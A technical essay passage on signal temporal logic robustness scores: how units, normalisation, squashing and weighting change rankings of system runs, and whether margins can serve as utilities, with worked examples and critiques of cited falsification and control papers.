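Mehdipour and colleagues use the scale problem to justify the rescaling in their arithmetic-geometric score. In their example, a robot's position, which runs from 0 to 10, must exceed 5, and its battery level, which runs from 0 to 100, must exceed 30. At position 6 and battery level 80 the margins are 1 and 50, so the standard score is 1, as it is at any battery level from 31 to 100. If the robot could use battery to move further from its position limit, a planner that maximises this score would drain the battery until the two margins were equal. Recording the charge in another unit would change where it stopped.

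In falsification, a difference in scale can keep one part of a formula from affecting the score that guides the search. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification*, consider the rule that whenever a car's engine runs above 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), its speed must be above 20. The score at each moment is $\max(4000-\text{rpm},\ \text{speed}-20)$. At 3,000 rpm and a speed of 60, the terms are 1,000 and 40, so the score is 1,000. To break the rule, the search has to find a moment with a fast engine and a slow car, but slowing the car from 60 doesn't change the score until the engine passes 3,960 rpm. If the engineer counts revolutions per hour instead, that threshold rises to about 3,999.3 rpm.

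The same problem arises in richer logics such as signal first-order logic, which lets a formula store a value and refer to it later, for example to require that a signal settle near some constant level after a switch. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, define a score for this logic that also uses maxima and changes of sign. They warn that when a formula combines signals in different physical units, the score "lacks a direct physical interpretation", a limit they trace to the standard STL score. Predicates in their logic can also compare two times, so a score may compare seconds with metres. They suggest normalising signals and thresholds by known operating bounds.

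### Dividing by the operating range

Rescaling the signals is the most common remedy, and Mehdipour and colleagues call it essential in practice. They rescale the signals to run from −1 to 1, then halve the difference between signal and threshold, which is the same as dividing the raw margin by the width of the original range. The robot's margins become $1/10=0.1$ and $50/100=0.5$.

Normalised margins do not depend on the choice of unit. If the speed range is 0 to 50 m/s, E's margin of 1.5 m/s becomes 0.03. In kilometres per hour, the margin is 5.4 and the range is 180 wide, which also gives 0.03.

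Normalisation does not eliminate masking, however. Before normalisation, the robot's minimum was 1 at every battery level from 31 to 100. Afterwards, it is 0.1 at every level from 40 to 100. The arithmetic-geometric score uses averaging, so it still rises with battery level, from 0.28 at 80 to 0.37 at 100.

The engineer must also know the range. If it is too wide, dividing by it makes every margin of that predicate small, so the predicate tends to decide the minimum even when it is far from being violated. Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, found a related distortion in an earlier score for traffic rules. Its normalising constant for "the two vehicles share a lane" had to cover vehicles very far apart sideways, which rarely occur. On 1,000 randomly chosen data points, its values stayed close to zero and spanned only 0.47 units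 on a scale from −1 to 1.

### Ranges that follow the formula

In *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, Peltomäki and Porres (2025) needed scores between 0 and 1 because their search tool trains a neural network to predict them. Their example requires that a car's speed stay below 50 for the first 10 seconds *or* that its engine exceed 2,700 rpm at some point in the first 30 seconds. Speed ranges from 0 to 120 and engine speed from 0 to 4,800 rpm. On one run, the speed peaks at 5 and the engine at 1,000 rpm. The margins are 45 and −1,700, so the score is 45.

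Dividing the speed margin of 45 by 2,100, the largest margin that any predicate can reach, gives about 0.02, which suggests a near violation although the car is barely moving. Peltomäki and Porres therefore find the predicate that decided the score and divide by its largest possible margin. For the speed condition that is 50, which gives $45/50=0.9$. For "always" and "eventually", they use the range at the deciding moment. They set the scores of failing runs to 0.

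Their method still takes the minimum and maximum of the raw margins and divides afterwards, so the units still determine which predicate sets the score. In their example, suppose the engine peaks at 2,744 rpm instead of 1,000. Its margin is 44, so the speed condition's margin of 45 is still the larger, and the scaled score is 0.9. At 2,746 rpm the engine's margin is 46, now the larger, and the scaled score drops to $46/2100\approx0.02$, even though the run did slightly better on the engine condition and no worse on the speed condition. Dividing each margin by its own range before taking the maximum would give 0.9 both times.

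Peltomäki and Porres acknowledge that a lower scaled score means a run is closer to violation only in proportion to the range. Their tool matched the leading falsification tools on the competition's benchmarks. But they don't compare the scaled score with a simpler one in any of their six research questions, so the result doesn't show that this way of scaling helped.

### Squashing large margins

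Some learning problems go wrong because a few scores are enormous. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues, 2022) trains a program to predict the score of a new formula from the scores of other formulas. The traces usually stay between −3 and 3, so "$x$ is at least 10" and "$x$ is at least 10 million" both fail on nearly every trace, but their scores differ by a factor of about a million. The paper therefore replaces each predicate function $f$ with $\tanh f$, where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Both predicates then score very close to −1.

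With three signals per trace, this cut the median relative error of the predicted scores from 4.5% to 0.6%. The predictor also got the yes-or-no verdict right more often.

Squashing does nothing for the ranking of D and E. The curve is increasing, so the smaller of two margins is still the smaller after squashing, and the larger is still the larger. It is also symmetric, so $\tanh(-f)=-\tanh f$. It therefore makes no difference whether one squashes every predicate or only the final score:

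$$\min(\tanh a,\tanh b)=\tanh\big(\min(a,b)\big)$$

The squashed score ranks traces in the same order as the standard score. In metres per second, D gets 0.964 and E gets 0.905. In kilometres per hour, D still gets 0.964 but E gets 0.999.

Applying $\tanh$ to the margins can even lose information. In double-precision arithmetic, $\tanh$ rounds to exactly 1 for inputs above about 19. If the gap is measured in centimetres, spare gaps of 2 m and 4 m both become 1, and a planner has no gradient to follow.

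Bortolussi and colleagues use a different rescaling to apply the same predictor to other systems. They subtract each variable's sample mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that every variable has a similar spread. This removes the unit, but the weight of a metre then depends on the sample. Suppose the standard deviations of gap and speed are 20 m and 4 m/s on a motorway, and 5 m and 5 m/s in town. Then 1 m/s is worth 5 m in the motorway sample and 1 m in the town sample. E ranks above D with the motorway scaling and below D with the town scaling.

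### Searching without comparing

Zhang and colleagues avoid comparing margins. Violating either $A$ or $B$ breaks the rule "always ($A$ and $B$)", so they run two searches, one to lower the score of "always $A$" and one to lower the score of "always $B$". At each step, an algorithm chooses which search to continue. This choice is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them.

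The payoff of each half is its "hill-climbing gain", the share of its highest score so far that the search has removed:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{highest score so far}-\text{latest score}}{\text{highest score so far}}$$

If the engine half's margin has fallen from 2,000 to 1,500 revolutions per minute and the speed half's from 40 to 20, the gains are 25% and 50%. Measured in revolutions per hour, the engine half's margin falls from 120,000 to 90,000, which is still a 25% gain because the unit cancels. One version of the method usually continues with the half that has the larger gain and occasionally picks at random. The other adds a bonus to the half it has tried less often.

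"Always ($A$ or $B$)" is harder to violate because both halves must fail at the same moment. When the search works on $A$, it scores $A$ only at the moments when $B$ already fails, and vice versa. In the engine example, it lowers the car's speed only at the moments when the engine is above 4,000 rpm. This relies on each half being easy to break separately, since otherwise there are usually no such moments.

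Zhang and colleagues tested their method against Breach, using the same underlying optimiser for both. They multiplied the speed by 0.01, 1, 10 and 1,000 in several transmission rules, and the mixture's deviation by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 in air-fuel rules. They report that their method was almost unaffected by the change of scale, and that it also did better than Breach on earlier benchmarks that suffer little from the scale problem. Part of its advantage therefore seems to come from dividing the search rather than from handling units.

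The method covers only these two forms of rule. Zhang and colleagues say that most industrial specifications have one of these forms, "always, if a trigger occurs, a countermeasure follows". The method also works only because falsification needs a single violation and no ranking. For D and E, which both comply, it would return two numbers per drive without showing which drive is safer.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that any fixed way of combining margins avoids the problem, and they note that using a sum for "or" and a product for "and" does not. The geometric mean avoids it in the narrow case where a formula contains only predicates, "and" and "always", and all margins are positive. Multiplying the speed margins by 3.6 then multiplies every drive's score by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. D and E both have a geometric mean of $\sqrt6\approx2.45$ in metres per second and tie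 in every other unit as well. But halving one margin and doubling another leaves this score unchanged, so a stationary car with 0.2 m of gap and 30 m/s of speed to spare also ties with D and E.

### Likelihood as a common scale

Lin and colleagues replace the margin with a unitless quantity, model predictive robustness, which measures how likely a predicate is to keep its current truth value over the next 1.5 seconds. Some traffic-rule predicates have no obvious margin. For example, whether two vehicles share a lane depends on whether the sets of lanes they occupy overlap.

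To compute it, they generate up to 1,000 possible short trajectories for the car, discard those that a real car could not drive, and take the other vehicles' movements from the recording. At each future time step, they count the share of trajectories on which the predicate still has its current truth value. The average of these shares is $P$. If the predicate holds now, its score is

$$\frac{P-P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}},$$

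where $P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest values of $P$ in the training data when the predicate holds. If it fails, the score is the corresponding negative number. Because the sampling is slow, they train a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between known examples, to estimate the score in about 4 milliseconds.

This score depends on things that a margin omits. For "the two vehicles share a lane", relative velocity mattered as well as position, which makes sense because a car drifting towards the lane marking will soon cross it.

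Lin and colleagues then used the score in a planner, along with terms for driving performance, on scenarios from German motorways. The planner had to keep a safe distance, avoid unnecessary braking and respect the speed limit. With the new score, 88.23% of its trajectories scored higher than the human driver's. With the earlier score, 53.95% did. They conclude that the method makes cars comply better than people do. But each version of the planner was graded with the score it was designed to raise, so the two percentages don't show which version drove more safely.

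The division by $P_{\max}-P_{\min}$ also undoes much of the common scale. Each predicate has its own two constants:

| Predicate, when it holds | $P_{\min}$ | $P_{\max}$ | $P$ at a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a safe distance | 0.196 | 1.000 | 0.60 |
| Keeps the lane's speed limit | 0.494 | 1.000 | 0.75 |
| Brakes abruptly | 0.387 | 0.415 | 0.40 |

Suppose the safe distance has a 70% chance of persisting and the speed limit has a 75% chance. Their scores are 0.63 and 0.51, so the minimum is the speed limit's score, even though the speed limit is less likely to be broken. Using $P$ itself, with a minus sign when the predicate fails, would order the satisfied predicates correctly.

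Even $P$ is a likelihood only under assumptions about driving. Lin and colleagues draw the car's final speeds uniformly from within 17.25 m/s of its current speed, and its final sideways position from 5 m on either side. A real driver on a quiet motorway mostly continues straight ahead, so with the uniform draw $P$ is closer to the share of possible manoeuvres that preserve compliance than to a likelihood. Lin and colleagues note that one can use another distribution if the driver's habits are known. This would change the scores and possibly the rankings. The number of seconds to look ahead is also a modelling choice.

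### How many metres equal one metre per second

Normalisation by range solves the problem of units in the narrow sense, but a range is also an exchange rate. Dividing gaps by $R_g$ metres and speeds by $R_s$ metres per second makes 1 m/s worth $R_g/R_s$ metres. For D and E, the result depends only on whether that ratio is above or below 4/3:

| What the engineer divides by | Metres per 1 m/s | D's score | E's score | Higher |
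|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges of 50 m and 50 m/s | 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 | D |
| Ranges of 100 m and 50 m/s | 2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | E |
| Sensor errors of 0.5 m and 2 m/s | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | D |

Replacing a gap sensor that reaches 50 m with one that reaches 100 m would therefore reverse the ranking, although it makes no difference to how safely either car drove. The engineer has to choose the "known operating bounds", which could be the sensor's reach, the largest value ever recorded or the legal limit, and each choice gives a different exchange rate between metres and metres per second. Writing predicates as signed distances repaired the guarantee in the distance reading, but it does not supply this rate, because computing the distance already requires one.

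*A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* recommends stating the normalisation used and separating conclusions that hold under every defensible normalisation from those that depend on a particular one. This is easy for two drives. The statement "D is better if 1 m/s is worth less than 1.33 m" contains more information than either score, and a reader who knows the application can check whether the condition is plausible.

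The rate in the last row of the table, which uses the sensor errors from the distance reading, is the easiest to justify as more than a convention. If the purpose is to be sure of the verdict despite imperfect sensors, the sensor errors determine the rate.

Another purpose can require a different rate and a different rule for combining the margins. Suppose the aim is to avoid hitting the car ahead if it stops suddenly. With a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 6 m/s², D needs about 88 m to stop from 27 m/s, and E needs about 96 m to stop from 28.5 m/s. E needs 8 m more but has only 2 m more gap, so D is safer. Here, 1 m/s of speed is equivalent to about 5.6 m of gap.

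If the engineer uses that rate in the minimum, D scores 2 and E scores 4, which is the wrong order. A large factor makes the speed margins so large that the gap margin alone sets the minimum, so giving each metre per second more weight makes speed matter less. In a collision, a lower speed makes up for a shorter gap, and a minimum cannot express that. Adding the margins at the same rate gives about 19 m for D and 12 m for E, which is the right order. But someone who adds margins treats them as amounts of one good, and has to justify their differences as well as their signs.

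## Whether margins can serve as utilities

Adding margins across requirements, or averaging them over many runs, treats the score as a utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is. A utility must rank outcomes. If outcomes depend on chance, its average must also rank gambles over those outcomes. If the outcome involves several requirements or affects several people, their utilities must also be comparable with each other.

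In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person can rank any two gambles and the rankings meet a few consistency conditions, then every outcome can be given a number $u$ such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average $u$. Only the zero and unit of $u$ are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures, so $u$ can only be replaced by $au+b$ with $a>0$. The relative sizes of differences in $u$ are therefore meaningful, as well as the order of its values, and economists call $u$ a cardinal utility.

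Suppose an engineer can choose between a spare gap of 2 m for certain and a gamble that gives 10 m with probability $p$ and −1 m, which breaks the rule, otherwise. If the margin is her cardinal utility, she is indifferent when $10p-(1-p)=2$, which gives $p=3/11$. She would then accept a gamble that breaks the rule 73% of the time in place of a drive that always keeps it, which few people who care about the rule would do.

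Most papers claim only that the score ranks behaviours. For example, the 2026 paper *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* takes a larger value to indicate stronger satisfaction. Even as a ranking, the score covers only the requirements someone has written down. In *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification*, Maler doubts that engineers ever have a complete list of requirements that divides all of a physical system's behaviours into good and bad. He regards STL as one more family of performance measures, good at capturing the order and timing of events but weak on other features, and he describes its score as oriented toward "extreme-case reasoning".

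### One requirement, many margins

A requirement divides traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. "$x$ is at least 0" and "$x^3$ is at least 0" divide them in the same way, so they are the same requirement. At $x=2$, however, the first formula has a margin of 2 and the second a margin of 8. If margins were utilities, going from 1 to 2 would be as good as going from 3 to 4 under the first formula, but under the second these steps would be worth 7 and 37. The requirement gives no reason to prefer either formula, and any increasing function of $x$ that is 0 at 0 would express it equally well.

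All these versions rank traces in the same order when there is one predicate, but they may not when there are two. In metres and metres per second, drive D had margins of 2 and 3 and ranked above drive E, whose margins were 4 and 1.5. If the engineer cubes only the speed margins, D still scores 2 but E scores about 3.4, so the ranking reverses although no unit has changed.

Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2013), in *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models*, answer this objection by treating the choice of predicate function as part of the formula, so that different functions give different formulas and therefore different scores. This is consistent, but it means that a formula contains more than a requirement. Two engineers who agree on exactly which drives are acceptable may still write formulas that favour different controllers.

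A defender of the distance reading can allow only signed distances, which rules out the cube and gives the margin a natural unit. But that doesn't make the margin a utility. Money has a natural unit too, and most people would still refuse to bet their house on a coin toss to win slightly more than its value.

### A sure pass against a gamble

Suppose controller P scores 2 on every run, and controller Q scores 10 or −1 with equal chance. Q breaks its requirement half the time. The table shows the average for each controller after different transformations of the score $s$:

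| Number averaged | P | Q | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 2 | 4.5 | Q |
| $s^3$ | 8 | 499.5 | Q |
| $\tanh s$ | 0.96 | 0.12 | P |
| $s$, but never more than 5 | 2 | 2 | tie |
| 1 if the formula holds, 0 if it fails | 1 | 0.5 | P |

None of these ranks a worse run above a better one. They disagree only when someone averages the scores, because the average depends on the distances between 10, 2 and −1. The usual definition of the score doesn't justify those distances.

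Aksaray and colleagues therefore treat maximising the probability of satisfaction and maximising the expected score as two separate problems. According to a theorem by Jones and colleagues, solving the second also solves the first for certain "eventually" formulas. This can be true only if the theorem's assumptions exclude choices like the one between P and Q.

*Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) argues that when a controller knows its targets' positions only as a probability distribution, it makes more sense to judge signals by probability than by robustness. It also gives the practical reason that the minimum and maximum in the robustness score make its expected value hard to calculate.

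### How scores spread in random systems

Bartocci and colleagues looked at the whole distribution of scores, so they did not have to choose between the two numbers. One of their models is the Schlögl system, a set of four chemical reactions in which the number of molecules of a substance X settles at either a low or a high level. X starts at 247 molecules, near the line dividing the two outcomes. The formula requires X to be at least 300 at some moment in the first 10 time units and to stay at or above 300 for the next 15.

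About 46% of runs satisfied the formula. The mean score was −53, but the successful runs averaged +170 and the failed ones −240. The mean therefore describes a typical run of neither kind. The satisfaction probability is also incomplete, as Bartocci and colleagues point out, because a system that hovers around 300 and crosses it in half its runs could have the same probability. The three averages are linked by

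$$
\mathbb E(R)=P\cdot\mathbb E(R\mid R>0)+(1-P)\cdot\mathbb E(R\mid R<0),
$$

where $R$ is the score and $P$ the satisfaction probability, provided that scores of exactly 0 have no probability. Like Bozkurt and colleagues, Bartocci and colleagues warn that the mean can be large even when the probability is small.

In their experiments, the mean score and the satisfaction probability usually moved together. When they varied the threshold of 300 between 50 and 600, the correlation was 0.84. This is not very informative, because in any model raising the threshold by 10 lowers every run's score by exactly 10, so the mean falls and the probability cannot rise. When they varied the rate of one reaction instead, the correlation was 0.97. This is a finding about the system, but changing the rate moves the scores of most runs in the same direction. P and Q differ in how widely their scores spread,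 and between them the mean and the probability do not move together.

To design systems, Bartocci and colleagues maximise the mean score minus a penalty, which applies when the satisfaction probability falls below a floor and is proportional to the shortfall. With a floor of 0.75, Q is 0.25 short. Its mean is 2.5 higher than P's, so the penalty must exceed 10 per unit of probability for P to rank above Q. The size of the penalty is thus another exchange rate. Their test of the method on the Schlögl system did not involve such a conflict, because the reaction rate with the best mean score, about 998 on a range from 50 to 1,000, also satisfied the formula in every run.

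They also did the reverse, keeping a model fixed and adjusting the formula to raise the mean score. The model was the repressilator, a ring of three genes that suppress each other so that their protein levels rise and fall. The formula requires each low level to be followed by a high one, and each high by a low, within a time window. With a window from 100 to 4,000 time units, the mean score was −25.9. The search led to a window from about 230 to 6,990, close to the widest allowed, which raised the mean to 17.2.

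Bartocci and colleagues take the wide windows found by the search as confirmation that the oscillation is irregular. But lengthening the window for "eventually" can never lower the maximum over that window, so the search would have favoured wide windows in any system. An engineer can improve the score by weakening the requirement, which is a reason not to compare scores across different formulas.

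### Judging a controller by its worst runs

Measures of tail risk fall between the average and the bare probability, and use only the bad end of the distribution. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) applies two of them to STL. The value-at-risk is a quantile, such as the score that 5% of runs fall below. The conditional value-at-risk is the average score of those worst 5%. The paper estimates such risks from simulated drives and uses them to find the least risky of four neural networks that keep a car in its lane, for five different requirements.

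P does better than Q on both measures for the usual small tails. The worst 20% of Q's runs all score −1, while the worst 20% of P's runs all score 2. P has the better conditional value-at-risk until the tail covers about 69% of runs. At 100%, conditional value-at-risk is the ordinary average, which is better for Q.

Comparing two controllers by the value-at-risk of their margins gives the same answer for $s$ and $s^3$, because cubing every score cubes each quantile. Conditional value-at-risk averages the scores within the tail, so cubing them may reverse the order of the controllers. But value-at-risk ignores everything beyond the quantile, so a controller whose worst 5% of runs miss by 0.1 m can get the same value as one whose worst 5% miss by 50 m.

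*Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) argues that a risk measure should cover both the probability and the severity of a violation, and it recommends choosing measures by axioms. Accounting for severity requires differences between margins to be meaningful. Lindemann and colleagues give them meaning by basing risk on the robustness degree, so the result reflects how large a disturbance a system can tolerate. However, their degree is 0 for every failing run, so it measures how safely runs pass but not how badly they fail.

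### What each rule will trade

Any rule that combines several margins into one score also determines how much of one margin it would give up for another. Suppose two requirements have normalised margins of 0.1 and 0.5, and the smaller one could rise to 0.11. The table shows how far the larger margin could fall before the score was back where it started:

| Rule for "and" | Largest acceptable loss |
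|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.400 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.156 |
| Geometric mean | 0.045 |
| Geometric mean with 1 added to each margin | 0.014 |
| Average | 0.010 |

These rules closely resemble rules in welfare economics for ranking societies by the well-being of their members. The minimum corresponds to maximin, which ranks societies by their worst-off member. Under maximin, no gain to others makes up for a loss to the worst-off, and a small gain to the worst-off justifies almost any loss to others. The average corresponds to utilitarianism, which lets one person's gain offset an equal loss to another.

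The arithmetic-geometric score of Mehdipour and colleagues lies in between. If all requirements hold, it increases with the product

$$
\prod_i (1+\eta_i).
$$

This has the same form as the bargaining solution John Nash proposed in 1950. Each party has a utility $u_i$ for every possible agreement and gets $d_i$ if the talks fail. Nash showed that a few conditions of fairness and consistency single out the agreement that maximises $\prod_i(u_i-d_i)$. If we treat the requirements as parties and their margins as utilities, the arithmetic-geometric score corresponds to setting every $d_i$ to −1. The resemblance is purely algebraic, since Mehdipour and colleagues chose the formula so that every margin would count.

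The score adds 1 to each margin, which explains why it falls so little when a rule barely holds. A formula that is simply false has the value −1 on this scale, so a rule that barely holds already counts as a gain of 1. Without the added 1, the reference point is the threshold itself, and the score for margins of 0.001 and 0.5 drops from 0.23 to 0.02.

The rules also depend on different features of the margins. For a formula made only of predicates, "and" and "always", and drives that satisfy it, an engineer could make three harmless-looking changes:

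| Rule | New unit for one quantity | New limit for one quantity | One margin cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Ranking can change | Ranking can change | Ranking can change |
| Average | Ranking can change | Ranking stays | Ranking can change |
| Geometric mean | Ranking stays | Ranking can change | Ranking can change |

Raising the required gap from 10 m to 11 m, for example, lowers D's gap margin to 1 and E's to 3, so E now has the higher minimum, 1.5 to D's 1. The ranking by average stays the same because the change lowers every drive's score by the same amount. This is a drawback, since it means the average ranks drives without regard to where the limits are. With the geometric mean, cubing one margin has the same effect on the ranking as counting that requirement three times.

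The comparison is harder when the requirements belong to different people. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction allows any zero and unit for each person's utility, so it provides no common scale for two people. Suppose a cyclist wants 1.5 m of clearance and a car's passenger wants to arrive within half an hour, and a drive leaves 0.3 m and 60 seconds to spare. Using the minimum requires knowing which of them is worse off, and using the average requires knowing whether another 0.1 m matters more to the cyclist than another 10 seconds to the passenger. The geometric mean requires neither comparison, but it treats an increase in spare clearance from 1 cm to 2 cm as equal to one from 1 m to 2 m.

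### Stating the priorities as weights

Defenders of the score can answer that exchange rates between margins are a matter of preference, and that the engineer should specify them. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) extends the logic for this purpose. Every "and", "or", "always" and "eventually" can carry positive weights, which affect the score but never change whether a signal satisfies the formula.

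In the motivating example, a car must reach a green area within 7 steps, stay in its lane and avoid a blocked part of the road. No path does all three. One path drives through the blocked area and another leaves the lane, both for 2 of 8 moments, and they get the same unweighted arithmetic-geometric score. If avoiding the blocked area has a larger weight than staying in the lane, the path that leaves the lane scores higher.

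For the minimum, they first divide each weight by the sum of the weights. They then multiply a violated term by its share $\bar p$ and a satisfied term by $1-\bar p$. Weights of 4 and 2, for example, give shares of ⅔ and ⅓. If both terms have a margin of 0.25, the score is $\tfrac13\times0.25\approx0.083$, and if both have −0.25, it is $-\tfrac23\times0.25\approx-0.167$. The heavier requirement determines the score in both cases, as one would want.

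But this formula treats success and failure unequally when there are many terms. For "always" over 100 equally weighted samples, each share is 0.01, so a steady margin of 1 m scores 0.99 and a steady violation of 50 m scores only −0.5. A controller equally likely to produce either run would have a mean score of about +0.25, compared with −24.5 under the standard score. In continuous time, the printed formula can even give a passing run a negative score if the window is shorter than one time unit, because the normalised weight then exceeds 1. The weights are safe for ranking single runs in the discrete case, but averaging the weighted scores is hazardous.

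Weights can also express a preference for acting early. For one "eventually" requirement, Mehdipour and colleagues compare three signals that all have a standard score of 1 and an arithmetic-geometric score of 0.375. When the weights halve with every step, the scores become 0.133, 0.300 and 0.666. When each weight is a tenth of the one before, they become 0.005, 0.090 and 0.945. Both weightings rank the signals in the same order, but the size of the gaps between scores depends entirely on the designer's choice of discount factor.

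For control, they maximise the weighted score minus 0.05 times the energy cost, subject to the weighted score staying above a positive threshold. The constraint keeps the specification satisfied. Above the threshold, the factor of 0.05 sets how much energy cost a unit of margin can offset, so the margin acts as a cardinal utility there. In their test, a robot had to visit region A or region B, which lay symmetrically on either side of its starting direction, and it went to the one with the larger weight. The test shows that weights can break a tie, but it doesn't show that they capture a real preference.

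### Learning the weights from people

An engineer can ask people which of two runs they prefer and look for weights that agree with their answers, instead of guessing the weights. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) introduced this method for weighted STL. Since the weights are positive, they cannot change the sign of a score, so no set of answers can make the system rank a run that breaks the formula above one that satisfies it. This is an advantage over methods that rely on people to prefer safe behaviour.

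Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, call what they learn a utility function. They look for the weights that put as many pairs of runs as possible in the right order. To simplify the problem, they take logarithms, which turn products of weights and margins into sums. For runs that satisfy the formula, this leaves every comparison unchanged because the logarithm is an increasing function. For runs that fail, they use the absolute values of the negative margins and swap the minimum and maximum. This step works only because the data concern order, and it would not preserve a ranking of gambles. What they learn is therefore a utility for ranking runs but not for ranking gambles.

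They also propose learning the weights from demonstrations, by choosing those that maximise the sum of the demonstrations' scores. But raising a weight never lowers the score of a run that satisfies the formula. If all the demonstrations satisfy it, setting every weight to its upper limit therefore gives the largest possible sum, whatever the demonstrators did. Only an added penalty on large weights could make the learned weights depend on the demonstrators' behaviour.

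Their main experiment predicts the finishing order of Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula has five parts, on laps completed, starting position, distance to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. They trained it on the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races and tested it on the 2025 race. Accuracy is the share of pairs of cars in the right order, so guessing would give about 50%:

| Cars included | Method | Training races | 2025 race |
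|---|---|---|---|
| Those that finished | Best of 10,000 random weightings | 86.7% | 82.5% |
| | Optimised weights | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| All | Best of 10,000 random weightings | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| | Optimised weights | 85.3% | 85.3% |

Optimising the weights clearly helped on the training races, but the gain on the new race was mixed, and one race is a small test. Without the lap-time rule and with all cars included, accuracy on the 2025 race fell to 64.7%, compared with 90.2% in training. The quality of the learned utility therefore depends heavily on which rules the engineer included.

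Some of these rules are always satisfied. One requires the share of laps completed to be at least 0, and another requires a starting position of 20th or better in a field of 20. The formula then only builds a scoring function, and the guarantee about safe and unsafe runs is irrelevant.

The weights are also hard to interpret. Karagulle and colleagues describe them as measures of importance and report that, among finishers, starting position ranked first. But their weighted "and" is $\min(w_1r_1, w_2r_2)$. If both rules hold, a larger weight makes a term larger and therefore less likely to be the minimum. If they ranked importance by the size of the weights, the top rule may be the one that affected the scores of rule-abiding cars least. Mehdipour and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying satisfied terms by $1-\bar p$, so a larger weight makes a satisfied term smaller.

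*Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2022) describes a way to infer priorities among requirements without asking anyone to compare runs. For each demonstration, a program scores every requirement and draws an arrow from each requirement to those with clearly lower scores. It averages the arrows over all demonstrations and, where two point in opposite directions, keeps the difference. In the resulting performance graph, the requirements at the top are those that demonstrators met by the widest margins.

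Suppose one demonstration scores 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for speed, and another scores 0.5 for safety and 0.6 for speed. The arrow from safety to speed averages 0.35 and the reverse arrow averages 0.05, so subtracting the second from the first leaves an arrow of 0.30 from safety to speed. A requirement's weight is the number of requirements minus the number ranked above it, so safety gets 2 and speed gets 1. The total score of a run is $2\times\text{safety}+1\times\text{speed}$.

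Puranic and colleagues report that the learned orderings matched those of participants in a driving study. Still, a wide margin is doubtful evidence that a rule matters to the drivers. If the engineer makes the safety rule stricter, the same drives meet it by less, and the program may rate safety as less important to them. The weighted sum also lets a high speed score offset a safety violation. With weights of 2 for safety and 1 for speed, a run with −0.2 for safety and 0.9 for speed gets 0.5, while a run with 0.1 for both gets 0.3, so the run that breaks the safety rule ranks higher.

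Their method also accepts human ratings, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 5. In a footnote, they assume that these ratings form an interval scale, so the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. Adding margins requires the same assumption, even after they squash the margins with $\tanh$.

### Margins beyond which more is worth nothing

Q's appeal came from the value of a score of 10. Capping the value of scores at 5 makes P and Q tie, and any lower cap makes P better. Caps make sense for safety because extra room adds nothing once a car has more than any plausible disturbance could use up.

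*Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* uses a strict form of this for time robustness. The designer sets a required level $\delta$, and the policy maximises the probability of reaching it. All runs that reach $\delta$ count equally, and runs that fall short count for nothing, however close they come. This goal depends only on the order of the scores, so cubing both the scores and $\delta$ changes nothing. The choice of $\delta$, however, can change which policy is preferred. At $\delta=2$, P always succeeds and Q succeeds half the time, but at $\delta=3$, P never succeeds and Q still succeeds half the time.

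A gentler cap replaces the margin $m$ with $F(m)$, the probability that a disturbance is too small to use up that margin, where $F(m)=0$ for runs that already fail. The average of $F(m)$ over all runs is the overall probability of complying despite the disturbance, so averaging $F(m)$ is legitimate, unlike averaging $m$ itself.

If the disturbance is equally likely to have any size from 0 to 3, P gets $F(2)=0.67$ and Q gets 0.5. If the range is 0 to 8 instead, P gets 0.25 and Q still gets 0.5. Q is then the better choice for someone who only wants compliance, since most disturbances would exceed P's margin of 2. The reward machines of Bozkurt and colleagues similarly converted margins into probabilities.

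This gives margins a defensible cardinal meaning, but it requires a distribution of disturbances, which the formula doesn't contain. It also counts all violations as equally bad. If it matters how badly a car fails, each kind of failure needs its own severity score. The distance to the threshold is a poor guide to severity, because entering a safety buffer is much less serious than hitting another car.

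### Putting satisfaction first

An engineer can also compare controllers by satisfaction probability and use the margin only to choose between equally reliable ones. P then ranks above Q without any assumption about the utility of a score of 10. Lindemann and Dimarogonas's controller worked this way in a deterministic setting, treating every rule as a constraint and maximizing the average margin.

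Always ranking probability ahead of margin is awkward when the probabilities are estimates. Bartocci and colleagues estimated each probability from 100 runs, which gives a standard error of 0.03 when the true value is 0.9. A difference between 0.90 and 0.91 is therefore mostly noise and should not outweigh a large difference in margin. Requiring a minimum probability, such as 0.9, avoids this, though someone has to choose the minimum.

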